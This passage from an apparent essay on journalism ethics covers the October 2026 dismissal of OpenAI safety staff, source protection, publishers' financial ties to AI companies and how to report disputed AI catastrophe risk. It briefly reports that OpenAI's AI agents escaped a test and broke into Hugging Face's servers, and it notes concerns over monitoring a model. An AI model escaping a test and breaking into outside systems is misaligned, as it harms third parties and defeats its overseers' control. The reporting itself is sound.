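The reporting also led others to look at OpenAI's agreements with employees. AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* followed in July 2024, and on 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman that such agreements might be keeping staff from going to regulators. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October, promises that the company won't retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith and says staff are free to contact government agencies, but it doesn't mention journalists.

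Piper obtained contracts from former employees who trusted her, read them carefully to the last page, and published the key documents so that readers could check them. This method did not require help from executives.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company confirmed the dismissals in a statement that day and said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

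Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident that July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed projects for the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported the reasons each gave.

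- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

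*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), describes a joint letter the three researchers published on 8 October. In it, they denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported concerns about whether people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

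On 9 October, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that this was a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini there had been several violations, but it did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation and has not published what they were.

The public knows that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff and that two of them had worked on a sensitive investigation, but not why they were dismissed. "Fired for raising safety concerns" and "fired for leaking" both go further than the evidence. The two accounts could be partly compatible, because someone can break a rule on information while doing safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. A reporter could test them by asking for Wang's request to the IT department, the rules on what Korbak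 could tell METR, METR's own record of those conversations, and examples of how OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same policies. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but a reporter can ask those employees whether they would agree to let it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers. The letter is news, but it adds no evidence about why the dismissals happened.

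### Protecting sources

Employees of AI developers who talk to reporters risk losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to reporting by The Information that is recounted in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

From the first contact, a source should use a personal phone and an encrypted app such as Signal to reach a reporter, and never a work device or network. They should agree at the outset whether the reporter may quote the source and how the story will describe the source. Reporters should explain that American whistleblower laws generally protect reports to regulators better than disclosures to the press, and suggest that the source see an independent lawyer before handing anything over.

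A leaked document can reveal who leaked it, because a company can send slightly different wording to different employees, and files can contain hidden data about who opened or printed them. Describing a document is often safer than publishing it, but readers then can't check it. Small details can also identify a source. If only four people attended a meeting, attributing a quote to "a person who was in the room" narrows the possible sources to those four.

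### Access, embargoes and exclusives

An embargo is an agreement to hold a story until a set time. It gives reporters hours or days to read a system card and call outside experts without racing to publish first. In return, the company gets coverage from many outlets at once, at a time it chose. An exclusive gives only one outlet an interview or visit, which adds to the pressure on that outlet to soften its coverage of the company.

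Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* scornfully attacks a report by *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose from an OpenAI demonstration, where he described employees greeting ChatGPT politely and cheering its better answers. The company had certainly chosen what Roose would see, but only someone in the room could have noticed how the staff behaved. Roose also wrote the *Times* story about OpenAI's whistleblowers, so going to a demonstration evidently doesn't stop a reporter from covering the company's critics.

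Executive interviews are most useful when the reporter gets an answer that can be checked later. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen to go at 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) set this remark beside the pressure that shareholders now put on Anthropic to make profits. The comparison doesn't commit Amodei to anything. A reporter could follow up by asking which release Anthropic delayed, by how long, and whether shareholders could have prevented the delay.

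Journalists can also use old interviews as evidence. In 2019 Brockman told Piper that artificial general intelligence shouldn't be "just a Silicon Valley thing" and that OpenAI wanted broad input. Five years later Piper could compare those statements with contracts that silenced the people who knew most about the company.

A reporter who refuses all access loses early copies, executives' explanations of their own reasoning and some chances to catch a mistake before publication. That is a considerable loss for a launch story but matters much less for an investigation. A newsroom with enough staff can have one reporter attend briefings and another investigate the company, so that the investigator has no invitations to lose. In either case, reporters should refuse to let a company approve quotations or preview the article, and should tell the audience about any conditions they accept.

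### Karen Hao and the books built on interviews

Karen Hao has reported on OpenAI both with and without its cooperation. In 2019 the company let her spend three days at its office for a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. The article, published in 2020, described OpenAI as secretive and competitive, contrary to its public ideals. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for about three years.

Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on roughly 300 interviews, many with current and former OpenAI employees. Much of it is about people a company profile would leave out, such as Kenyan contract workers who sorted disturbing text for OpenAI's safety filters and Chileans who opposed a planned data centre. Hao compares AI developers to colonial empires that take labour and resources from poorer places.

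Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, came out the same month. Hagey interviewed Altman and many of his friends, relatives and colleagues. The book explains how Altman thinks and how OpenAI made its decisions. Although Altman cooperated, the book also details the evidence that senior colleagues gathered against him before the board dismissed him in 2023.

The two approaches are useful for different questions. A labeller in Nairobi knows what the work paid and how it affected people, but not why OpenAI chose the contractor. An executive may know why, but has an incentive to remember the decision favourably. Hao's approach is better at finding harms that company insiders wouldn't mention, though a few vivid cases can't show how typical they are, and a book organised around harms will tend to neglect benefits. Her reporting also needs the same checking as any other. In late 2025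 the writer Andy Masley pointed out that *Empire of AI* had overstated the Chilean data centre's water use, relative to that of local residents, by a factor of about a thousand because of a mistake in units. Hao issued a correction.

### Companies' complaints about coverage

Altman complained on X in 2025 that some people writing books about OpenAI were intent on twisting things, and named Hagey and Ashlee Vance as the only authors the company had cooperated with. He didn't name an error, so editors had nothing to check. OpenAI's objection to the use of Brockman's journal was much better, because anyone could compare the snippet with the full entry. Masley's complaint about the water figure was better still and led to a correction.

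Companies have a stronger case against coverage that treats every internal change as a scandal. OpenAI's decision to split up its catastrophic-risk team looked like a retreat from safety, but The Next Web also gave the opposite reading, that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, and that moving its members into the groups that build the models puts their analysis next to the engineering. Reporters can ask whether those people can still delay a release, since that determines which reading is right.

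Coverage can also punish companies for disclosing problems. Regulators and journalists learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI itself disclosed it. If a company that reports an incident gets a month of hostile headlines while a silent competitor gets none, executives will learn to keep quiet. A fair reporter says who disclosed the problem and asks the other developers whether anything similar has happened to them.

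Most disputes over fairness are easier to settle before publication. A reporter should send the company each factual allegation in writing, with a realistic deadline and enough detail for the company to respond. The reporter should then print the substance of each reply next to the allegation. A day may be enough for a question about one contract, but a company facing forty claims about events over five years could reasonably ask for a week.

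## Disclosing the media's own financial interests

Many news organisations that cover AI companies also sell articles to them, use their products or are suing them. These interests can bias coverage for or against the companies. A newspaper that earns millions from OpenAI has a reason not to offend it, while one that is suing OpenAI gains if judges and politicians come to see the company as a thief. Readers can take these interests into account only if the outlet discloses them.

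### Licensing deals

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles for training models or answering users' questions. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists more than 40 of them. The largest is OpenAI's May 2024 agreement with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. News Corp owns *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. The deal evidently didn't stop the *Journal* from embarrassing a company that pays its owner, though one article isn't enough to tell whether the paper dropped other stories.

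Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Vox published its second article about OpenAI's exit agreements. From then on, Vox needed to disclose the deal in every story about OpenAI.

Public lists of deals are incomplete. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 announced deals, 24 of them with OpenAI, and cited a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. Even if that guess is far too high, an outlet's absence from a list doesn't show that it has no deal. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* said that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. In a small country, OpenAI may therefore be paying the newsroom with the most reporters.

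Some publishers are suing some AI companies while selling content to others. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI but licenses its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, as CJR notes. CNN and USA Today Co. have sold content to Meta, according to Digiday, and Everything-PR lists both among the publishers suing AI companies. A general statement that one of these outlets "has commercial relationships with AI companies" would not tell readers which companies pay it and which it is suing.

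### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, saying they had copied millions of its articles to build their products. The companies rely on fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the market for it.

The judge had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each one. American law normally sets statutory damages of at least $750 per work, which would total at least $8.1 billion. A court might count far fewer works, but a win could still be worth much more to publishers than any licensing deal announced so far.

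On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 court filings that supported it, including one from the US government, and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which had asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not. If the judge agrees, both sides can claim a victory. For now, journalists can report that the companies used articles without permission, but they should not state as fact that this was theft.

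### Advertising, lost readers, owners and tools

AI companies buy advertising from media outlets. OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial, for example, ran on Fox in February 2025. An outlet can't list every campaign because they change too often, but it can tell its audience when an AI company is a major advertiser or sponsors a particular programme.

An AI company can also hurt a publisher that has no dealings with it. When Google or a chatbot answers a question directly, fewer people click through to the article that supplied the answer, and the publisher loses advertising revenue and possible subscribers. This gives almost every news organisation a reason to resent AI companies, whether or not it has sued one.

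Ownership creates less visible ties. Jeff Bezos owns *The Washington Post* and is a large shareholder in Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns both the Grok chatbot and X, where many journalists find and publish news. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online technology talk show, and said the show would keep its editorial independence. Viewers of a TBPN interview with an OpenAI rival still need to know that OpenAI owns the show.

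Newsrooms also depend on AI companies' products. If a newsroom has built its archive search on one company's model, a price rise or loss of access would disrupt its work. This interest is much weaker than a $20 million contract, and it is now so common that a standing note on the outlet's website is probably enough to disclose it.

### Sulzberger's case for resisting AI companies

On 1 June 2026 A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, asked news executives from more than 60 countries to resist what he called "brazen theft". He was speaking in Marseille at a congress of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, and the Reuters Institute republished the speech as *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*.

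Sulzberger argued that AI companies need skilled staff, computing, energy and data, and pay for everything except the data. Private American investment in AI was nearly $350 billion in 2025, and he estimated that less than half of 1% of it goes to the people who create that data. As AI products draw readers away from publishers, the publishers can afford fewer reporters, and the AI companies eventually lose a source of new information.

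Sulzberger asked publishers to defend their rights, examine licensing offers carefully, lobby for new laws and work together. The laws would make bots identify themselves, require AI companies to disclose whose work they use, and hold the companies liable for defamatory answers. He also said that licensing can be reasonable and that *Times* staff use AI tools.

The economic argument is strong, because a chatbot can't attend a trial or persuade a frightened employee to talk. The evidence that AI has caused the damage so far is weaker. Traffic to the largest newspapers tracked by Comscore fell by more than 45% on average over four years, but social networks were also sending fewer readers to news sites then. Sulzberger also accused the companies of violating "settled law", although the judge in his own newspaper's case had not yet ruled.

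The *New York Times* chief has a large stake in being believed. The *Times* had spent more than $20 million on its AI lawsuits, according to Tobitt (2026) in *New York Times chief*, which also mentions the Amazon deal. WAN-IFRA gave him a platform despite having an interest on the other side, since OpenAI (2026) lists it as a partner since 2024 in a training programme that has served over 165 newsrooms.

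### What this requires of the *Times*'s news pages

A publisher may campaign for its business interests, but its reporters must not become part of the campaign. Nobody working on the *Times*'s lawsuit should assign AI stories or see them before publication, and reporters should describe the companies' legal arguments in terms the companies would accept. An editor could check once a year whether the paper gave rulings against it as much prominence as rulings in its favour.

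The newspaper also has to report on itself. According to a column in The New Republic, the business side issued the speech as a press release, but the news, business and opinion sections did not mention it. The column attributes this to newsrooms' old habit of not covering themselves. That habit prevents boasting, but here it kept a relevant fact from readers of the paper's AI coverage. The column came from Covering Climate Now, a journalism collaboration that endorsed Sulzberger's appeal, so it is not neutral either.

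*Times* articles about OpenAI usually mention the newspaper's lawsuit against the company. Anthropic is a harder case. The *Times* has not sued it, but Sulzberger said in the speech that Anthropic had been unwilling to pay for the journalism it uses. Three months later, the *Times* published Mestre's challenge to Anthropic's enzyme announcement. CNN's later account was similar, so there is no sign that the *Times* exaggerated the challenge, but a story like that should still mention the publisher's criticism of the company.

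### Who pays for journalism about AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is an American nonprofit that trains journalists, pays them to spend nine months in a newsroom and makes grants for reporting. It also owns *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy. In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the promise for the news site Semafor, in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

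OpenAI supports journalism on a larger scale. The table combines figures from Abu-Fadel (2026), *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*; *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*; and two Axios reports, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) and *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Credits let recipients use the company's products for free.

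| Funder | Recipient | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute, for AI specialists in local newsrooms | October 2024 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, which funds local news | July 2026 | $5 million, plus $3 million in credits |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute, for more AI specialists | September 2026 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits |
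| Tarbell Center | NPR, for the video podcast *Machine Gods* | October 2026 | $480,000 |
| Tarbell Center | NPR, for its "Power and Influence" desk | October 2026 | $250,000 |

Tarbell pays for reporting about AI companies, so its money is more closely tied to individual stories than OpenAI's grants, most of which help newsrooms use AI. But newsrooms also report on OpenAI, and its credits encourage them to build on its products.

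**Tarbell's donors.** Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that began by giving away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89% of it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave another 8%. Both funders are concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so a story on Anthropic or a competitor may need to mention those investments as well as the funders' views on safety.

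Tarbell promises a firewall between its donors and its own work, and another between itself and the newsrooms it supports. It names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* makes a similar promise about its funders and states the publication's belief that AI could pose risks to society as a whole.

These promises came under pressure in late 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell had received money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then added a disclosure. OpenAI was right that readers should have known. But the institute had supplied only about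 1% of Tarbell's money, and Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said OpenAI was attacking the reporting without addressing its findings.

Critics who favour faster AI development say newsrooms are accepting free labour from a movement with an agenda. Defenders reply that editors at the host newsrooms direct the fellows. Tani found that some fellows' stories had been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, but still advised editors to think twice because the public trusts the media so little. Semafor also had an interest to disclose because it had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow, though it published none of the fellow's work.

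A donor who pays for a reporter on AI rather than housing influences what a newsroom covers, even if a firewall stops the donor from changing articles. Nonprofit newsrooms generally accept this. AJI, which publishes the Washington news site NOTUS, follows an industry standard that allows gifts for particular topics but gives donors no right to review the work. Editors can reduce donors' influence by paying for some AI reporting out of their own budget.

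The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit separate from the Pulitzer Prizes, started its AI Accountability Network in 2022 to fund reporting on how governments and companies use AI. Early backers included the Open Society Foundations and a technology ethics lab that the University of Notre Dame runs with IBM. The center says its donors have no control over the journalism. Karen Hao, who wrote a book heavily critical of OpenAI, has led the center's training for reporters.

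**Video makers.** The Future of Life Institute also funds online creators who make videos about AI risk, and AI companies pay creators to promote their products. American consumer rules require creators to disclose payment for endorsing a product, but those rules may not cover a video that argues for or against AI regulation. Creators should disclose payment for those videos too, aloud and near the start, because many viewers never open the description.

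**OpenAI's grants.** Ben Werdmuller, a former technology director at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, took part in the Lenfest programme. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026), he wrote that he never felt pressure to abandon ProPublica's caution about AI. *The Seattle Times*, one of the first newspapers that OpenAI and Microsoft funded through Lenfest, later printed excerpts from Sulzberger's speech. Both are encouraging signs of editorial independence, though Werdmuller is a satisfied participant and the speech ran on an opinion page.

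Axios had the exclusive on OpenAI's July grant to the American Journalism Project. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) had reported that OpenAI was paying for newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. An outlet that reports good news about a company that has funded it should disclose the funding in the article itself.

Recipients can also lose the money suddenly. Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, but CJR later reported that Facebook's parent company had ended most of its arrangements. A newsroom may be more reluctant to upset a funder when its grant is about to expire than when the grant has just begun.

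### Whether the money changes coverage

Some research suggests that advertisers can influence coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie et al., 2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car recalls when the manufacturer had advertised with them regularly. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that advertised with them. It did not find this at two national newspapers, so the effect may depend on how much an outlet needs each advertiser.

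Neither study covers licensing deals or grants. A researcher could test their effect by coding an outlet's articles about OpenAI for a year before and after a deal, along with those of similar outlets that signed nothing. Comparing the two changes would control for general shifts in opinion about OpenAI. The study would also have to count investigations that editors dropped, or at least check whether fewer were published, because a cautious editor is more likely to drop a story than to praise the company.

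### What an adequate disclosure contains

An adequate disclosure names the company or donor, describes the connection, and gives the amount or states that it is confidential. It also explains how the connection relates to the story and whether the funder had any say in it. The disclosure should appear where the company or donor first comes up, not only on the outlet's funding page. That page is also useful because it can list every deal, grant and lawsuit with dates.

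Some conflicts need more than disclosure. *Transformer* bars reporters from covering a company where their spouse works and from owning individual shares in companies it covers. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, any reporter with a brokerage account has been able to buy its shares, so newsrooms without a rule on share ownership need one.

NBC could have avoided the complaint about its 2025 story by including this sentence near the top: "The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays this reporter's salary, has received $150,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a group that appears in this story; neither organisation chose the subject or saw the article before publication." This would have worked only if the part after the semicolon was true.

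## Reporting a disputed risk of catastrophe

Even a reporter with no financial interest in AI has to present a danger that well-informed people disagree about. Suppose a guest on a radio programme says that AI systems already escape human control, that they will probably kill everyone, and that governments must therefore stop the companies. These are a claim about what systems can do now, a forecast, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Fairness requires something different for each, so inviting someone to say the opposite may not be enough.

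### What balance requires

Evidence can settle most disputes about what AI systems can do now. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, so a programme doesn't need a guest who denies it. A programme can usefully include Gebru and Bender's argument that poor security was to blame for the year's incidents, because they dispute the explanation, not that the incidents happened.

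Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in advance, so reporters should give the range of informed opinion and the reasons behind it, and press anyone who is certain either way.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on values, so AI researchers have no special authority on the question. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and disagree about whether to go ahead, because one gives more weight to the diseases AI might cure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's reply to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The reply combines a forecast about China with a judgement that falling behind would be worse than the danger of continuing. A reporter can ask China specialists about the forecast, but should ask politicians and the public about the judgement as well.

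A survey question can combine how likely people think a catastrophe is with how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey of 111 national security experts, which the Future of Life Institute supported. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing to keep America's lead. Someone could be in that 61% because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they would accept very little risk.

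People can also support the same policy while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, so a report on it shouldn't imply that all the signatories expect one.

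### False balance in climate coverage

False balance means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of it, covers four leading American newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The researchers found 3,543 news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002, coded a sample of 636, and compared the stories with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

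In the 340 stories that discussed the cause of warming, they found:

| How the story treated the cause | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation | 52.65% |
| Both views, but with emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, but with emphasis on doubts about human causes | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

Most stories therefore made scientists look evenly divided when they weren't. Coverage had largely matched the science in 1988 and 1989, but that changed in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Boykoff and Boykoff also cite earlier research suggesting that reporters use balance as a substitute for checking claims when they lack the time and expertise to do so.

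The study found balanced coverage even more often in stories about what to do (78.20%), but this is weaker evidence of bias. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts that false balance is a problem in reporting on the science, argues that the study conflates scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. Climate scientists can show that emissions cause warming, but whether cuts should be voluntary or compulsory also depends on who pays, so a newspaper that presented both policies was not necessarily misleading its readers.

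Newspaper coverage of climate change has since improved. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and judged that about 90% of the articles they coded were accurate about its human causes.

The BBC changed more slowly. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body, and concluded that the BBC sometimes gave marginal opinions too much attention because it applied its impartiality rules too rigidly. Six years later, Radio 4's *Today* programme let Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, falsely claim without challenge that world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The regulator Ofcom ruled that the BBC had broken accuracy rules. In September 2018 the website Carbon Brief published an internal note telling BBC staff that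 they could be impartial without including an outright denier of climate change. The note still allowed for sceptics in debates about how fast or severe future change would be and what governments should do, a distinction close to the one AI coverage needs.

### Weight-of-evidence reporting

The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter tells the audience how many informed people hold each view and why. The reporter can still quote a dissenter but also says how unusual that view is.

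Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave people different articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read a balanced article were less certain that vaccines were safe, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than those who read only the case against a link. Kohl and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies*, found that describing how expert opinion was distributed between the two claims could undo some of this extra uncertainty.

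Adding "most scientists disagree" to an article that gives both sides equal space may only partly correct the impression that experts are evenly split. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side, and they were worse at distinguishing the issues on which the experts agreed from those on which they were split, even though they had the correct count in front of them.

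### Why AI is different

Climate reporters had a scientific consensus to report, but AI researchers have no similar agreement about extinction. *Media Influences*, an encyclopedia entry on false balance, cites a 2004 study of 928 scientific papers, none of which explicitly rejected the view that people were changing the climate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of catastrophe by prominent people in AI, which range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. The list doesn't use one definition of catastrophe, so some of the spread comes from people answering different questions.

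Experts disagree about priorities too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

Experts may disagree partly because some of them are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. That doesn't prove that learning the arguments makes people worry, since people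 who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

A reporter who copies the climate remedy too literally can therefore go wrong in two ways. One is to write "Scientists warn that AI will kill us," which implies a consensus that doesn't exist. The other is to leave out the danger because most researchers think it unlikely, which treats it as a fringe theory. A debate between one person who expects doom and one who dismisses it is also misleading because it leaves out everyone in between.

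Many researchers have both hopes and fears about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 68.3% of respondents thought that AI able to do every task better than people would be more likely to turn out well than badly. Of these optimists, 48.4% still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Respondents agreed more about AI safety research, with 70% wanting society to give it a higher priority, and journalists can fairly report this as a majority view among those surveyed.

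### What the 2023 survey asked

Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded. To see whether wording affected the answers, the team randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
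|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Half of the respondents gave the median or less. The means are much higher because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist can honestly report either figure but has to say which one it is.

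The second row shows an inconsistency. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so a disaster of that kind can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The exact size of the gap means little, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers.

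Wording changed other answers even more. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues also cite a separate study by Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of the extinction risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.

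Journalists and commentators have often left out these details. In a *New York Times* essay of March 2023, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill, and We're Out of Blue Pills*, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of more than 700 researchers had put the risk at 10% or more. They were citing the 2022 version of the survey, which had 738 respondents. Only 162 of them answered the question about loss of control, and their median was 10%. Another 149 answered the general question, and their median was 5%.

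Critics object to the survey itself. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the results overstate researchers' concern.

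In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace's most persuasive point is that the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, so enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the result. On the Karger study, Grace argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1% and is unlikely to write 5%. But Grace accepts that respondents may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment, so shortening the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" can mislead.

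The survey is good evidence that concern about catastrophe was common among AI researchers in 2023, but poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because the respondents are not skilled forecasters. They expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture came three years later. That mistake doesn't show whether 5% was too high or too low.

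### Newer surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, seems at first to contradict Grace's smaller survey. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% saw more risks than benefits. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) includes a team member's account of the answers to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, another 4% mentioned the alignment or control of AI, and 10.6% named malicious use.

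The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. "Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry" is accurate, but "AI researchers aren't worried about extinction" overstates the finding. The fieldwork was also done in the summer of 2024, and Grace, who runs the rival survey, notes that only 4% of those invited responded.

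On 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the most recent survey of AI researchers. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Their answers concern policy, so reporters cannot convert them into a probability of extinction. Before using the result in a headline, a reporter should find out how many researchers took part and how the organisers chose them.

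The most useful recent source of probabilities is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's results from May and June. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

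| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

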